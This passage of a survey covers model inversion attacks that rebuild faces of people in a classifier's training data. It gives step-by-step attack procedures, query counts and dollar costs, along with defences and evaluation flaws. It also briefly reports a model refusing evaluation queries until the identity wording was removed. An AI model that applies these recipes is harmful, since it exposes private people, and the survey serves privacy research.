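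The comparison puts the three older designs at a disadvantage, because they were made for 64 by 64 pixel images and Qiu and colleagues had to enlarge their generators. At the original size, with public photographs from the same collection as the private ones, KEDMI reached 73% and Zhang and colleagues' attack reached 18%. These figures come from *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which proposes changing the generator during the attack.

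PPDG begins with an ordinary attack and selects the reconstructions whose scores stay highest under random changes to the image. It uses these "pseudo-private" images as stand-ins for the real photographs. For each stand-in, it finds a similar face that the generator already produces readily, then adjusts the generator's weights slightly so that this face looks more like the stand-in. A new search with the adjusted generator is more likely to find faces like the private ones, and the attacker can repeat the cycle. One round raised the Plug-and-Play Attack's accuracy on a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA from 80.8% to 88.5%. On FaceScrub, the gain was about four percentage points.

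PPDG could in principle reinforce its own mistakes, since a wrong face among the stand-ins would steer the generator in the wrong direction. The selection step guards against this, and PPDG did better with selected stand-ins than with random ones. Further rounds of tuning also improved the results.

Diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise step by step, have overtaken GANs in much of image generation, but the evidence for their use in inversion concerns a somewhat different target from ordinary classifiers. *DiffMI* (2025) attacks face-recognition systems that compare faces by lists of measured features instead of assigning them to fixed classes. It uses a general diffusion model with no target-specific training and performs nearly as well as attacks that require it.

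### Success on undefended classifiers

In July 2026, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* still listed the Plug-and-Play Attack, IF-GMI and PPDG as the state of the art for high-resolution pictures. Some of the newest measurements come from *Confidently Wrong*, published in November 2026. Its target classifiers had no defence, took pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and recognised either the 530 people in FaceScrub or the 1,000 people with the most photographs in CelebA.

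| Private photographs | Network | Plug-and-Play | PPDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| FaceScrub | DenseNet-121 | 90.1% | 95.7% |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| CelebA | DenseNet-121 | 65.1% | 70.6% |

Random guessing would be right about 0.2% of the time on FaceScrub and 0.1% on CelebA. Qiu and colleagues reported that IF-GMI reached 91.2% accuracy on a ResNet-152 trained on CelebA, compared with 80.6% for the Plug-and-Play Attack.

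Small differences between attacks mean little unless they come from the same experiment. For the Plug-and-Play Attack on a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, Struppek and colleagues measured 92.7%, the PPDG paper 77.9% and *Confidently Wrong* 85.9%. Each group trained its own target and evaluation classifiers and chose its own settings. The resulting spread of 15 points is larger than most of the gains reported for new attacks. An attacker can also tune the settings to the target, as Smith and colleagues did when they reached 96.9%.

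### How similar the public photographs must be

Early experiments gave the attacker very favourable public data. Zhang and colleagues split CelebA in two and used one part as the private photographs and the other as the public ones. No person appeared in both, but the photographs shared the same style, cropping and kind of subject. In their PPDG paper, Peng and colleagues took the public photographs from FFHQ instead, and the accuracy of KEDMI fell from 73% to 41%, and that of the original generative attack from 18% to 9%. They also mixed private photographs into the public set in varying proportions, and found that attacks became steadily less successful as the two sets became less alike.

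The number of public photographs matters less than how closely they resemble the private ones. When Zhang and colleagues cut the public set from 1,000 people to 100, attack accuracy fell by at most seven points. Switching to PubFig83, a collection with more sunglasses, lowered accuracy by 21 to 30 points, but rotating and cropping its faces to match the private photographs recovered more than half of the loss. Accuracy in these tests reached about 80%, compared with 28% to 46% in the main experiment. Judging by the baseline figures, the attacker here also had a photograph of the target with the centre of the face blocked out.

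Later experiments are more realistic. Smith and colleagues note that FFHQ has no people in common with FaceScrub or CelebA, and its pictures also look different, showing whole heads and backgrounds while the private photographs are tight crops. An attacker targeting a face classifier can download a suitable generator, so the need for public data is hardly a limit. It is a greater obstacle for other kinds of classifiers. Struppek and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs a sufficiently large set of pictures of the same kind when no ready-made generator exists.

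### What the generator adds to a face

A sharp reconstruction contains much that the classifier never learned. The FaceScrub photographs show almost no background or clothing, yet StyleGAN2 adds both. It also produces faces at a far higher resolution than the classifier's training photographs, so the finest details of skin and hair must come from the generator. A classifier needs to learn only enough about Anna to distinguish her from the other people in the training set. If her hairline doesn't help with that, the generator will fill in a plausible one.

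Zhang and colleagues checked which visible traits their reconstructions got right. They compared three methods in which the attacker had no photograph of the target.

| Trait | Plain search | Generator alone | Generator with target classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 47% | 51% | 74% |
| Glasses | 63% | 78% | 90% |
| Blond hair | 55% | 64% | 78% |
| Youth | 51% | 61% | 70% |

The target classifier contributed information about every trait, but the generator alone was right about glasses 78% of the time. Someone looking at a single reconstruction could not tell which traits the classifier supplied. These figures come from the 2020 attack, and reconstructions from later attacks match the private photographs more closely. On FaceScrub, Struppek and colleagues measured FaceNet distances of about 0.7 between their reconstructions and the nearest private photograph, compared with a baseline of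 0.63 for the dataset. With the MetFaces generator, the distance was above 0.9.

If the attacker already has a partly hidden photograph, even more of the result comes from sources other than the target classifier. With the centre of the face blocked out, the generator alone produced the right person 34% of the time. Adding the target classifier raised this to about 80%. Only that increase, about 46 percentage points, measures what the classifier leaked. An evaluation classifier may also accept a wrong face, so high attack accuracy is weaker evidence of a likeness than it appears.

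### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in text. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) extended generative inversion to such models. They fine-tuned four open models on face photographs to answer the question "Who is the person in the image?" with a name. The CelebA face dataset has no names, so they invented 1,000.

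The answer is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the picture and the tokens before it. The first attack they tried adjusts the generator's code after each token in turn. A better version averages the loss over the whole name before each adjustment. Averaging still treats all tokens alike, although the first part of a name may depend on the face while the rest follows almost automatically from the first part. The best version therefore weights each token's loss by how much attention the model pays to the picture when predicting it:

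L = Σ βᵢ Lᵢ, where βᵢ = αᵢ / Σ αⱼ

Here Lᵢ is the loss for token i and αᵢ is the model's total attention to the picture at that token. The attack recalculates the weights at every step. It needs the model file because a service would not normally return attention values.

On LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, the evaluation classifier recognised 21.8% of the FaceScrub reconstructions from the token-by-token attack, 33.5% from the averaged attack and 37.6% from the weighted attack. On the other three models, the rate for the weighted attack was between 13% and 25%. These rates are far below those for ordinary face classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that training leaves the picture-processing part of many vision-language models unchanged, so the private information ends up mainly in the language part. With the averaged and weighted attacks, more than 95% of the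 final pictures made the model give the target's name, so the search itself nearly always succeeded.

People who compared the reconstructed faces with the private photographs accepted 53% to 61% of the reconstructions as matches, far more than the evaluation classifier did. The gap was widest for MiniGPT-v2, where people accepted 57% and the classifier accepted 15%.

All of these figures come from models that the researchers had trained to name a fixed list of people, which makes the models similar to face classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues also show celebrity photographs beside similar-looking reconstructions from LLaVA as its developers released it. These examples suggest that a general model can leak faces from its training data, but they come without a success rate, so they don't show how often this happens.

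### Medical images and tables

Medical images suit the method because hospitals and researchers have published large collections from which a generator can learn. Zhang and colleagues attacked a network that assigned chest X-rays to one of seven disease classes. They used 10,000 X-rays as private data and another 10,000, with different diagnoses, as public data. Their attack reached 71% accuracy, while the plain search reached 14%, no better than guessing among the seven classes. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) also tested their attack on chest X-rays and reported gains in accuracy, realism and variety.

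We can learn little about patients' privacy from these results, because each class was a disease that many patients shared. A system that matches new scans to a patient's old ones would pose a greater privacy risk, since each of its classes would be one person.

Tables of records are harder to attack this way. A picture changes smoothly as its code changes, so a gradient can guide the search. A column such as marital status has no value halfway between "single" and "married", and a single record usually mixes such columns with numbers like age and income. The survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025) notes that this mixture calls for other techniques. Its example, TabLeak, reconstructs records from the updates exchanged in federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together by sharing updates instead of records. Someone with only the finished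 model file would not see those updates.

For finished models trained on tables, the best measurements are still of attacks on a single missing field, where the attacker can try every value. A generator trained on public records could help fill in several fields at once. But it would also give the attacker the same knowledge of the population that imputation uses, and Jayaraman and Evans found that imputation alone often did as well as an attack on the model. A fair test of a generative attack on tables would therefore have to give imputation the same public records and count only what the model added.

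## Attacks through a prediction service, and what limiting its answers achieves

The generative attacks on face recognisers described so far use the classifier's weights to compute a gradient. An attacker who can only send pictures to a service needs another way to tell which changes to a picture will help. Confidence scores make this fairly easy. If the service returns only a name, attacks still work but usually need far more queries.

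### Estimating the gradient from scores

The most direct way to estimate the gradient is to change the input slightly and measure how the score changes. For the two-feature classifier used earlier, p = σ(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), the score at (0, 0) is 0.3775. Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the score by 0.0047, and raising x₂ by 0.01 lowers it by 0.00235. Dividing both changes by 0.01 gives (0.47, −0.235), the same gradient as the one calculated from the weights.

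The number of queries grows with the number of inputs, which is why the 2015 query attack on whole pictures needed about 20,000 queries per step. If the attacker searches over a generator's latent code of 512 numbers instead, the same procedure takes about 1,000 queries per step. That still adds up to hundreds of thousands of queries over hundreds of steps, so many attackers use searches that only compare scores. Mirror, for example, uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the highest-scoring codes. According to *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it uses 100,000 queries to find starting points and another 20,000 for each person.

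### Training a local surrogate

An attacker can also train their own classifier, a surrogate, to imitate the service. They have the surrogate's weights, so they can run any white-box attack on it.

Li and colleagues found that most queries are wasted when a surrogate is trained in the obvious way, by sending the service generated faces and fitting the surrogate to the scores it returns. When they sent 20,000 generated faces to a recogniser of 8,631 people, two thirds of those people were never the top answer, and only 9% were the top answer five times or more. Even with 40,000 faces, more than half the people were never the top answer.

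The SMILE attack extracts more information from each of the service's answers. It builds a surrogate for the service's model by taking a recogniser trained on other people's faces and retraining only the last layers. It uses three versions of those layers, which have to disagree to some extent. The surrogate learns from the full list of scores because a person who is never the top match may still rank seventh for some faces. Faces whose top match rarely appears in the service's top tens also get about five times as much weight in training as faces whose top match appears there constantly.

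One such surrogate, trained with 2,500 queries, classified only 20% of the private photographs correctly, compared with 7% for plain training. It doesn't need to be accurate, because it only supplies a starting point. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate, then improves the resulting face with 1,000 queries to the real service for each target. The same surrogate can be reused for every target, so attacking one person takes 3,500 queries and attacking fifty takes 52,500.

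SMILE used a generator trained on FFHQ to attack a ResNet-50 trained on the 8,631 people. It reached an attack accuracy of 69% or 74%, depending on the surrogate's design. The Plug-and-Play Attack, which had access to the weights, reached 98%. The published percentages imply that each test covered 49 people, so each person accounts for about two percentage points in a single run.

### Reinforcement learning and inverse networks

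In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) uses this to search for a latent code. The current code s is the state, and the action is to propose another code a. The next state is the blend αs + (1 − α)a, which keeps the face from changing too abruptly. The program earns a reward if the classifier assigns the current face to the target, another if it assigns the proposed face to the target, and an exploration bonus if the two faces get different labels.

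Shou reports an attack accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA for PPO-MI, compared with 76.3% for RLB-MI, an earlier attack of the same kind. The number of queries is less certain. Shou lists 20,000 for PPO-MI and 40,000 for RLB-MI, but also mentions 40,000 training episodes for PPO-MI, and every step in its pseudocode makes two queries. Li and colleagues put RLB-MI at 80,000 queries per person.

An attacker can instead train a second network to run the classifier backwards. The attacker sends the service many pictures, records the scores, and trains the network to turn each list of scores back into its picture. To reconstruct Anna, the attacker feeds it a list with 1 for Anna and 0 for everyone else. This requires no further search, but the results have been poor. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, measured an attack accuracy of 1.67%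 for this method on CelebA. They suggest that a generator makes better use of the public photographs.

Someone who obtains the scores for another user's picture can also use an inverse network to try to recover that picture. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, treat this as a separate task. The attack exposes people who use the service, who may not be in the training data.

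An attacker without suitable public pictures can have an image generator make some. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025), Ye, Zhu and colleagues prompt a generator for pictures of each class and discard those the target classifier mislabels. They then add noisy copies of the rest, increasing the noise until the label changes, and remove outliers. This suits classes that a prompt can describe, such as "cat". It helps much less when the class is a private individual whose face the generator has never learned.

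### Finding a direction from labels alone

With label-only access, a small change to the picture usually changes nothing in the answer. BREP-MI, the attack that Kahla and colleagues designed for this setting, relies on the idea that the most typical members of a class lie far from its boundary. It looks for the boundary and moves away from it:

1. Generate random faces until the service assigns one to the target. Call its latent code z.
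2. Pick 32 random points on a sphere of radius R around z, generate a face from each, and ask the service to label them.
3. If all 32 faces get the target's label, save z as the best code so far, multiply R by 1.3 and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, average the directions of the points that got some other label, and move z a short way in the opposite direction. If the new face no longer gets the target's label, undo the move. Return to step 2.
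5. Stop after 1,000 rounds at the same radius without success, and return the saved code.

Step 4 moves z in the direction

(1/N) · Σ Φ(z + Ru) · u

where each u is the direction of one of the N points, and Φ is 0 if that point gets the target's label and −1 if it doesn't.

An attacker can estimate the direction of the gradient from a few labels. Suppose the two-feature classifier returns only "target" or "other", and it labels the candidate (1, 1) "target". On a circle of radius 1 around the candidate, the points to the right and below are also "target", while the points to the left and above are "other". Moving away from the two "other" points gives the direction (1, −1), which is within 19 degrees of the true gradient direction, (2, −1). A step to (1.25, 0.75) raises the hidden confidence from 0.62 to 0.78, although the returned label is "target" both times. Kahla and colleagues proved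 that for linear classifiers the expected direction approaches the true gradient direction as the radius grows.

For deep networks, too large a sphere makes the estimate worse. On a CelebA recogniser, the evaluation classifier accepted 23% of the faces whose sphere had reached radius 2 and 80% of those at radius 12.55, but only 60% at radius 21, which very few searches reached. BREP-MI's overall accuracy was 75.67%, compared with 82% on the same recogniser for KEDMI, which used the weights. When the public photographs came from FFHQ, BREP-MI fell to 46% and KEDMI to 48%.

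An attacker can also train a surrogate when the service returns only labels. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023), Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues first trained one on public photographs labelled by the target classifier. White-box inversion of that surrogate succeeded for only 5.87% of targets, partly because some private people resembled few of the public faces. To address this, their attack, LOKT, trains a generator and a surrogate together. The generator produces a face for a requested person, the target classifier labels it, and the surrogate learns from that label. The surrogate also gives the generator the gradient that the service doesn't provide. As the generator improves, the surrogate gets more training examples of every private person, and the same white-box inversion succeeded for 42% of targets. A stronger white-box attack on several surrogates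 at once reached 93.93%.

A surrogate trained on labels alone can still tell a strong match from a weak one. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to networks learning general patterns first. The surrogate therefore soon becomes confident about faces that clearly show a person's typical features, and the target classifier tends to be confident about the same faces.

Other label-only attacks use similar methods. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses the classifier's error rate to estimate how far records lie from its boundary, converts these distances into artificial confidence scores, and trains an inverse network on the scores. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) trains a diffusion model on public pictures labelled by the target classifier. The attacker can then give the diffusion model a label and get a picture without any search.

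### What the attacks cost

| Attack | Answers used | Queries | Attack accuracy | People in the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE | Scores | 3,500 for one person, 52,500 for fifty | 69–74% (ResNet-50) | 8,631 |
| PPO-MI | Scores | 20,000 | 79.7% | 1,000 |
| BREP-MI | Label | 18.0 million in total | 73.9% | 1,000 |
| LOKT | Label | 12.7 million in total | 93.9% | 1,000 |

The accuracies are not directly comparable, because SMILE attacked a larger classifier and its public photographs came from a different collection than the private ones. In the other three rows, the public and private photographs came from the same collection.

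The totals for the label-only attacks come from Nguyen and colleagues. Kahla and colleagues report that BREP-MI uses only 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. If the 18 million covers the 300 people in their experiment, that is about 60,000 each. The stopping rule probably explains much of the difference, since 1,000 unsuccessful rounds add about 33,000 queries after the search has found its best face.

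Commercial face-recognition services charge $0.001 or more per query, according to Li and colleagues. At $0.001 per query, attacking one person with SMILE would cost $3.50, and attacking the whole classifier with LOKT would cost about $12,700. LOKT uses all its queries to train the generator and surrogates, so attacking one more person adds no query fees.

### Returning only the label

If the service hides its scores, an attacker can no longer use small changes in them to guide a search. The attacker can instead look for the points where the label changes, or train a surrogate model on the labels. Judging by the table, this raises the number of queries needed for a whole classifier from thousands to millions, which is a real obstacle if the service also limits queries.

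Returning only labels is more effective when the classifier covers many people. BREP-MI can't start until some generated face gets the target's label, and LOKT also needs examples of each person. Li and colleagues judged it impractical to attack every person in the 8,631-person recogniser with labels alone. An attacker who doesn't care whom they expose can concentrate on the people whose labels come up often.

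### Rounding the scores

Rounding hides small changes in the score, but an attacker can sometimes still estimate the gradient by taking larger steps. At (0, 0), the two-feature classifier's score is 0.378, which a service that rounds to the nearest 0.05 returns as 0.40. Raising x₁ by 0.01 increases the score by 0.0047, to 0.382, which the service also returns as 0.40. Raising x₁ by 0.5 from (0, 0) increases the score to 0.622, which is returned as 0.60, while raising x₂ by 0.5 lowers it to 0.269, which is returned as 0.25. Dividing the changes in the returned scores by 0.5 gives (0.4, −0.3) as an estimate of the gradient. Its direction is only about 10 degrees from the true gradient's.

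Rounding was one of the first defences researchers tested. In 2015 Fredrikson and colleagues rounded the scores of their softmax regression to multiples of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and ran the query attack at each setting. At 0.05 the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and at 0.1 it produced no image. The attack probably failed at 0.1 because a blank picture gives each of the forty people a score of around 0.025, which rounds to zero and still does after any tiny change to the picture. The search then can't tell which changes raise the score.

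Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that a service could return useful scores and still resist the attack, but acknowledged that they had not tested attacks adapted to the rounding. An attacker today could start from a generated face that already scores well and make larger changes to it. They could also ignore the scores and run BREP-MI, which needs only the label that the service still returns. Rounding scores therefore can't protect the training data better than hiding them.

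### Adding noise

Random noise in the scores also hides small differences. Noise of about 0.02 would hide a change of 0.0047 but not the change of 0.245 produced by the 0.5 change in x₁. The attacker can also reduce the noise by averaging the answers to repeated or nearly identical queries.

An attacker can average out noise in the labels just as easily. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran BREP-MI against a CelebA recogniser that returned a random wrong name 5% of the time. Attack accuracy fell only from 73% to 71%.

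Adding noise to the input and taking a vote worked better. For each query, the service makes 100 noisy copies of the picture, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Small changes to the picture then rarely change the answer, so the attacker learns less about where the boundary between labels lies. With moderate noise, attack accuracy fell to 21% while the recogniser still named 98.4% of the test photographs correctly. With the strongest noise, attack accuracy fell to 4%, but the recogniser lost much more accuracy.

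The accuracy figures may make the defence look better than it is, because the undefended recogniser named all 1,000 test photographs correctly, and the noise could cause more errors on harder photographs. The vote also multiplies the service's computing work by 100. The vote gave modest protection on a table of insurance records. An attacker who knew everything except a person's age could narrow the age to a range of 23.5 years without the vote and 30 years with its strongest version. That version reduced the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 84%.

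The likely way round this defence is to build a surrogate, a copy of the protected classifier. Jin and colleagues tested the vote against BREP-MI at its recommended settings. They separately tested whether an attacker could copy a classifier of everyday objects protected in the same way, and found that the copy got worse mainly when the protected classifier did. Attacks such as LOKT depend on a surrogate, so the low figures for BREP-MI may not apply to them.

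A service can also deliberately alter each list of scores to reduce what it reveals beyond the input's class. *Stealthy Shield Defense* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Liu and Zhu added this defence to an iris recogniser whose weights they had already stored at reduced precision. The success rate of the BREP-MI attack fell from 63% to 37%, and the recogniser's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 87.6%.

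### Query limits, logs and accounts

A query limit reduces how many answers an attacker can collect, though each answer remains as informative as before. Suppose a service allows each account 1,000 queries a day. SMILE would need four days for one person, BREP-MI about two months, and LOKT nearly 35 years for the whole classifier. The limit is therefore much more effective if the service returns only labels than if it returns scores. An attacker with a hundred accounts could cut LOKT's time to about four months, so the service needs to look for accounts that are working together.

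Logging gives the provider a chance to notice an attack and stop it, though it doesn't hide anything from the attacker. Li and colleagues point out that a search for one person sends the service a long run of similar faces, which is easy to spot. Surrogate attacks are probably harder to detect this way. LOKT's queries are varied faces of many people, and so are SMILE's first 2,500 queries.

Authentication limits answers to account holders. The other two controls depend on it, because a provider can't count or block the queries of someone it can't identify. An attacker can get past it with stolen credentials or by becoming a customer.

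### When the attacker has the file

The service applies all these controls, so they have no effect on an attacker who has a copy of the file. Fang and colleagues note that an attacker with white-box access sees the output before any rounding or noise is applied.

Someone who steals the model file can still run every query attack, so having the file never leaves them worse off. *Stealthy Shield Defense* states that the latest query attacks have outperformed the best white-box ones. But in high-resolution tests by Li and colleagues, the Plug-and-Play Attack, which had the weights, beat the query attack SMILE on every recogniser, although on one by less than a percentage point.

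Liu and Zhu found that PLG-MI, a white-box attack, got no usable gradient from classifiers whose weights and internal values had been rounded to 8-bit numbers. But an attacker with the file for such a classifier could still run BREP-MI or LOKT on their own computer, where millions of queries take only computing time.

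## How reconstructions are judged

Most of the success rates quoted so far are attack accuracies, which measure how often a second classifier identifies a reconstruction as the target person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) checked these classifications in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* and found that the second classifier also accepts most reconstructions that don't resemble the target. By their measure, an attack with an accuracy above 90% may produce a recognisable face less than a third of the time.

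### The evaluation classifier

Researchers mostly judged reconstructions by eye until Zhang and colleagues introduced the standard procedure along with the first generative attack. The tester trains an evaluation classifier E on the same private photographs and names as the target classifier, usually with a different network design. Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that E identifies as the person the attack was trying to reconstruct.

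Many papers also report top-5 accuracy, which counts a reconstruction as a success if the attacked person is among E's five highest scores. In the strongest attack by Nguyen and colleagues on the vision-language model LLaVA, top-5 accuracy was 66%, compared with 38% for the top answer alone.

The target classifier can't be used to judge reconstructions, because the search has already raised its confidence in them. Even the meaningless patterns that the plain search finds on deep networks would count as successes. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026), a study of tampered open-source components, nevertheless counts a success whenever the target classifier gives the intended label, so its success rates are not comparable with attack accuracy.

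A separate classifier E still has a weakness because it must assign every image to one of the people it was trained on, with no option for "none of these". If E was trained on 530 people, a face that looks slightly more like Anna than like any of the other 529 counts as Anna, even if nobody who knew her would agree.

E also learned from the same photographs as the target classifier, so the two may share quirks. In *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) avoid this by training their evaluation classifier on separate data. Such data is easy to get for their classes, which are everyday objects and military vehicles. For faces, the tester would need a second set of photographs of each private person.

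### Distance, realism and human judgement

The commonest companion measure uses a face-recognition network such as FaceNet, which turns each face into a list of numbers and places photographs of the same person close together. The tester takes the distance from the reconstruction x̂ to the closest private photograph of the attacked person:

distance = minᵢ ‖F(x̂) − F(xᵢ)‖

Here F(x) is FaceNet's list of features for picture x, and the xᵢ are that person's training photographs. A smaller distance means a closer likeness, but distances can only be compared within the same network. For example, the LLaVA reconstructions were 0.73 from the private photographs in FaceNet's features and 135 in the evaluation classifier's. Some papers average the distance over several nearby photographs instead of taking the closest one, or compare raw pixels.

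A tester can turn a distance into a yes-or-no verdict by setting a threshold. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) does this for a related attack, which rebuilds a face from the list of numbers that a recognition system stores for it. The reconstruction passes if a different recognition network scores it as similar enough to the real face. The threshold is set where that network wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Unlike an evaluation classifier, this test can reject a face outright.

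Realism is measured separately, usually with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the average features of all the reconstructions, and how those features vary together, with the same statistics for real photographs. It does not measure whether each reconstruction matches the right person, so if an attack reconstructed all 530 people perfectly but attached the wrong name to every face, its FID would not change.

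Pixel-by-pixel comparisons can mislead. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) points out that a flawed picture of a face may still reveal the person's identity, and that a high similarity score may come mostly from the background. It recommends reporting a measure of re-identification alongside any measure of picture quality.

Human judgement comes closest to measuring the harm that people worry about, but it is slow, and the results depend on the task. The 2015 study used line-ups, while Nguyen and colleagues had people compare each reconstruction with private photographs of the target. Nguyen and colleagues report 4,240 participants in their FaceScrub study, exactly eight for each of the 530 people in the dataset, so the figure may count answers instead of individuals.

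### Wrong faces that pass

Ho and colleagues tested the evaluation classifier on reconstructions that the target classifier had classified as the target person but that did not resemble that person. For comparison, they took the same number of ordinary photographs from FFHQ, labeled each as a random person in the private data, and counted how often the evaluation classifier predicted that label.

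| Attack and private photographs | Evaluation classifier | Non-matching reconstructions accepted | Ordinary non-matching photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-and-Play, FaceScrub | InceptionV3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| Plug-and-Play, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 reconstructions, 700 of which resemble the target. If the evaluation classifier accepts all 700 and 89.04% of the other 300 (267), the reported accuracy is 96.7% when the true figure is 70%. Errors this large also obscure improvements. At the same error rate, a better attack that produced 800 good likenesses would score 97.8%, so the reported accuracy would rise by only about one point when the true accuracy rose by ten.

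Ho and colleagues explain the errors by comparing these faces to Type I adversarial examples, in which a person sees someone else but the classifier's answer stays the same. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture made to fool one network also fools another, especially if both learned the same task from similar data, as the target and evaluation classifiers do in the standard procedure.

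The two-feature classifier from earlier, whose search ended at (1.16, −0.58), shows how this can happen. Suppose an evaluation classifier trained on the same four records learned slightly different weights and computes σ(1.8x₁ − 1.2x₂ − 0.5). It also separates the four records correctly, but it gives the reconstruction a confidence of 0.91 and the real target record at (1, 1) only 0.52. Both classifiers learned that a low second feature favours the target, but their training didn't require them to learn how low that feature can realistically be.

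The experiment doesn't show that all the accepted faces are adversarial in this sense. Any wrong face that the target classifier accepts fits the formal definition, whatever the reason, so the argument depends on the gap between 89% and 1%. But the ordinary photographs showed random strangers, while the search had moved each reconstruction towards the target's features. Some of the rejected faces may therefore look more like the target than like anyone else on the list. Photographs of lookalikes would have made a stricter comparison.

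Smith and colleagues, a different group, also found that attack accuracy depends heavily on the evaluation classifier. When they rescored saved reconstructions with one trained to withstand adversarial examples, attack accuracy for an undefended FaceScrub classifier fell from 82% to 46%. On CelebA it rose slightly, from 46% to 52%, and for some specially trained classifiers it rose much more. A single evaluation classifier can therefore overstate or understate leakage.

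### A language model as judge

Ho and colleagues propose replacing the evaluation classifier with a multimodal language model, a general model that accepts pictures as well as text. It has not been trained to sort faces into the private list of names, so patterns that fool the target classifier should fool it less often. They showed Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each reconstruction beside four private photographs of the attacked person and asked whether they depicted the same individual. They instructed it to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. Judging 71,880 reconstructions cost about $21.

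On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini correctly classified 94% of matching pairs and 96% of non-matching ones. Reconstructions are harder to judge. Ho and colleagues had four people label each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of those that people considered a match, but also 22.88% of those that people did not. Dropping the other 85 probably made the test easier than the real task.

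In another comparison with human judgement, Gemini wrongly accepted 15.13% of non-matches and the evaluation classifier 43.70%. Gemini is therefore the better judge, but the classifier's error rate here is only about half the 89% in the main experiment. At that lower rate, the measured accuracy of the attack with 700 good likenesses in 1,000 would be 83%, still 13 points too high.

The language model's answers also depend on details of the set-up. In repeated tests of one attack, changing the reference photographs moved the success rate by less than half a point, while rewording the question moved it by about three points. ChatGPT-5 refused more than three quarters of the queries until Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity, after which it refused 2% or fewer. All the faces in these tests belong to celebrities, who probably appear in the model's training data, and the model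 may do worse on private individuals.

### Twenty-seven attacks rescored

Ho and colleagues re-examined 27 setups from published work, 23 of them on undefended classifiers, using Gemini as the judge. The table shows some of the results. The target was a ResNet-18 in the FaceScrub rows and a VGG16 in the CelebA rows.

| Attack and private photographs | Public photographs | Attack accuracy, evaluation classifier | Success rate, Gemini |
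|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-and-Play, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |
| KEDMI, CelebA | CelebA | 73.1% | 69.5% |

Qiu and colleagues reported that IF-GMI worked almost as well from artworks as from photographs, but by Gemini's ratings, hardly any of the faces that started from artworks (the MetFaces row) resemble the target. No setup reached 80%. The remaining four setups had defended classifiers, and Gemini's ratings put the defences in a different order from the evaluation classifier's results.

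In the first row, the evaluation classifier accepted 94.6% of the faces that Gemini labeled a match and 90.1% of the rest. At those rates, attack accuracy would fall between 90.1% and 94.6% no matter how many faces resembled the target. It would show that the search had worked but give almost no information about likeness.

Gemini's rates are not exact either. If it wrongly accepts a fifth of non-matches, most of the 28% in the first row could be errors. But its error rate evidently varies, because it accepted only 1.6% of all faces in the MetFaces setup. It is also unclear why KEDMI, an older attack on small pictures, does so much better than the Plug-and-Play Attack. KEDMI's public photographs came from the same collection as the private ones, which helps the attacker, but small pictures also show less detail that could reveal a mismatch.

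On vision-language models, the evaluation classifier accepted far fewer reconstructions than people did, but Gemini's rate was close to people's. For LLaVA, Gemini accepted 61% and people accepted 57%. The classifier's low rate fits Ho and colleagues' explanation. A model that writes names as text differs more from the evaluation classifier than another face classifier does, so patterns that fool such a model should transfer less well to the evaluation classifier. The agreement between Gemini and people is encouraging, although the same research group produced both studies.

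### Three meanings of success

A reconstruction can count as successful if it resembles its class, identifies a person or reproduces a particular training image. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure data reconstruction, so a reported "success" may be any of the three.

The least demanding standard is that a reconstruction resembles the class, and most attacks aim for this. Struppek and colleagues compare the attacker to a police sketch artist and say that their attack doesn't try to recreate the training data. There is strong evidence that attacks can recover features typical of a class. Some of it comes from the knowledge extraction score, which measures how well a new classifier trained on the reconstructions recognises the private photographs. The classifier can recognise them only if the reconstructions capture real differences between the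 classes.

There is good evidence that reconstructions identify people, but it is much weaker than attack accuracy suggests. In most of the tests on undefended classifiers, people and Gemini recognised the target in about 30% to nearly 80% of reconstructions. However, those tests put photographs of the right person beside the reconstruction, which matches the position of an attacker who already suspects who the person is. An attacker who knows the class only as a number would have to search among many strangers. If the judge wrongly accepted 4.4% of them, as Gemini did with real FaceScrub photographs, a search through a million people would return 44,000 false matches.

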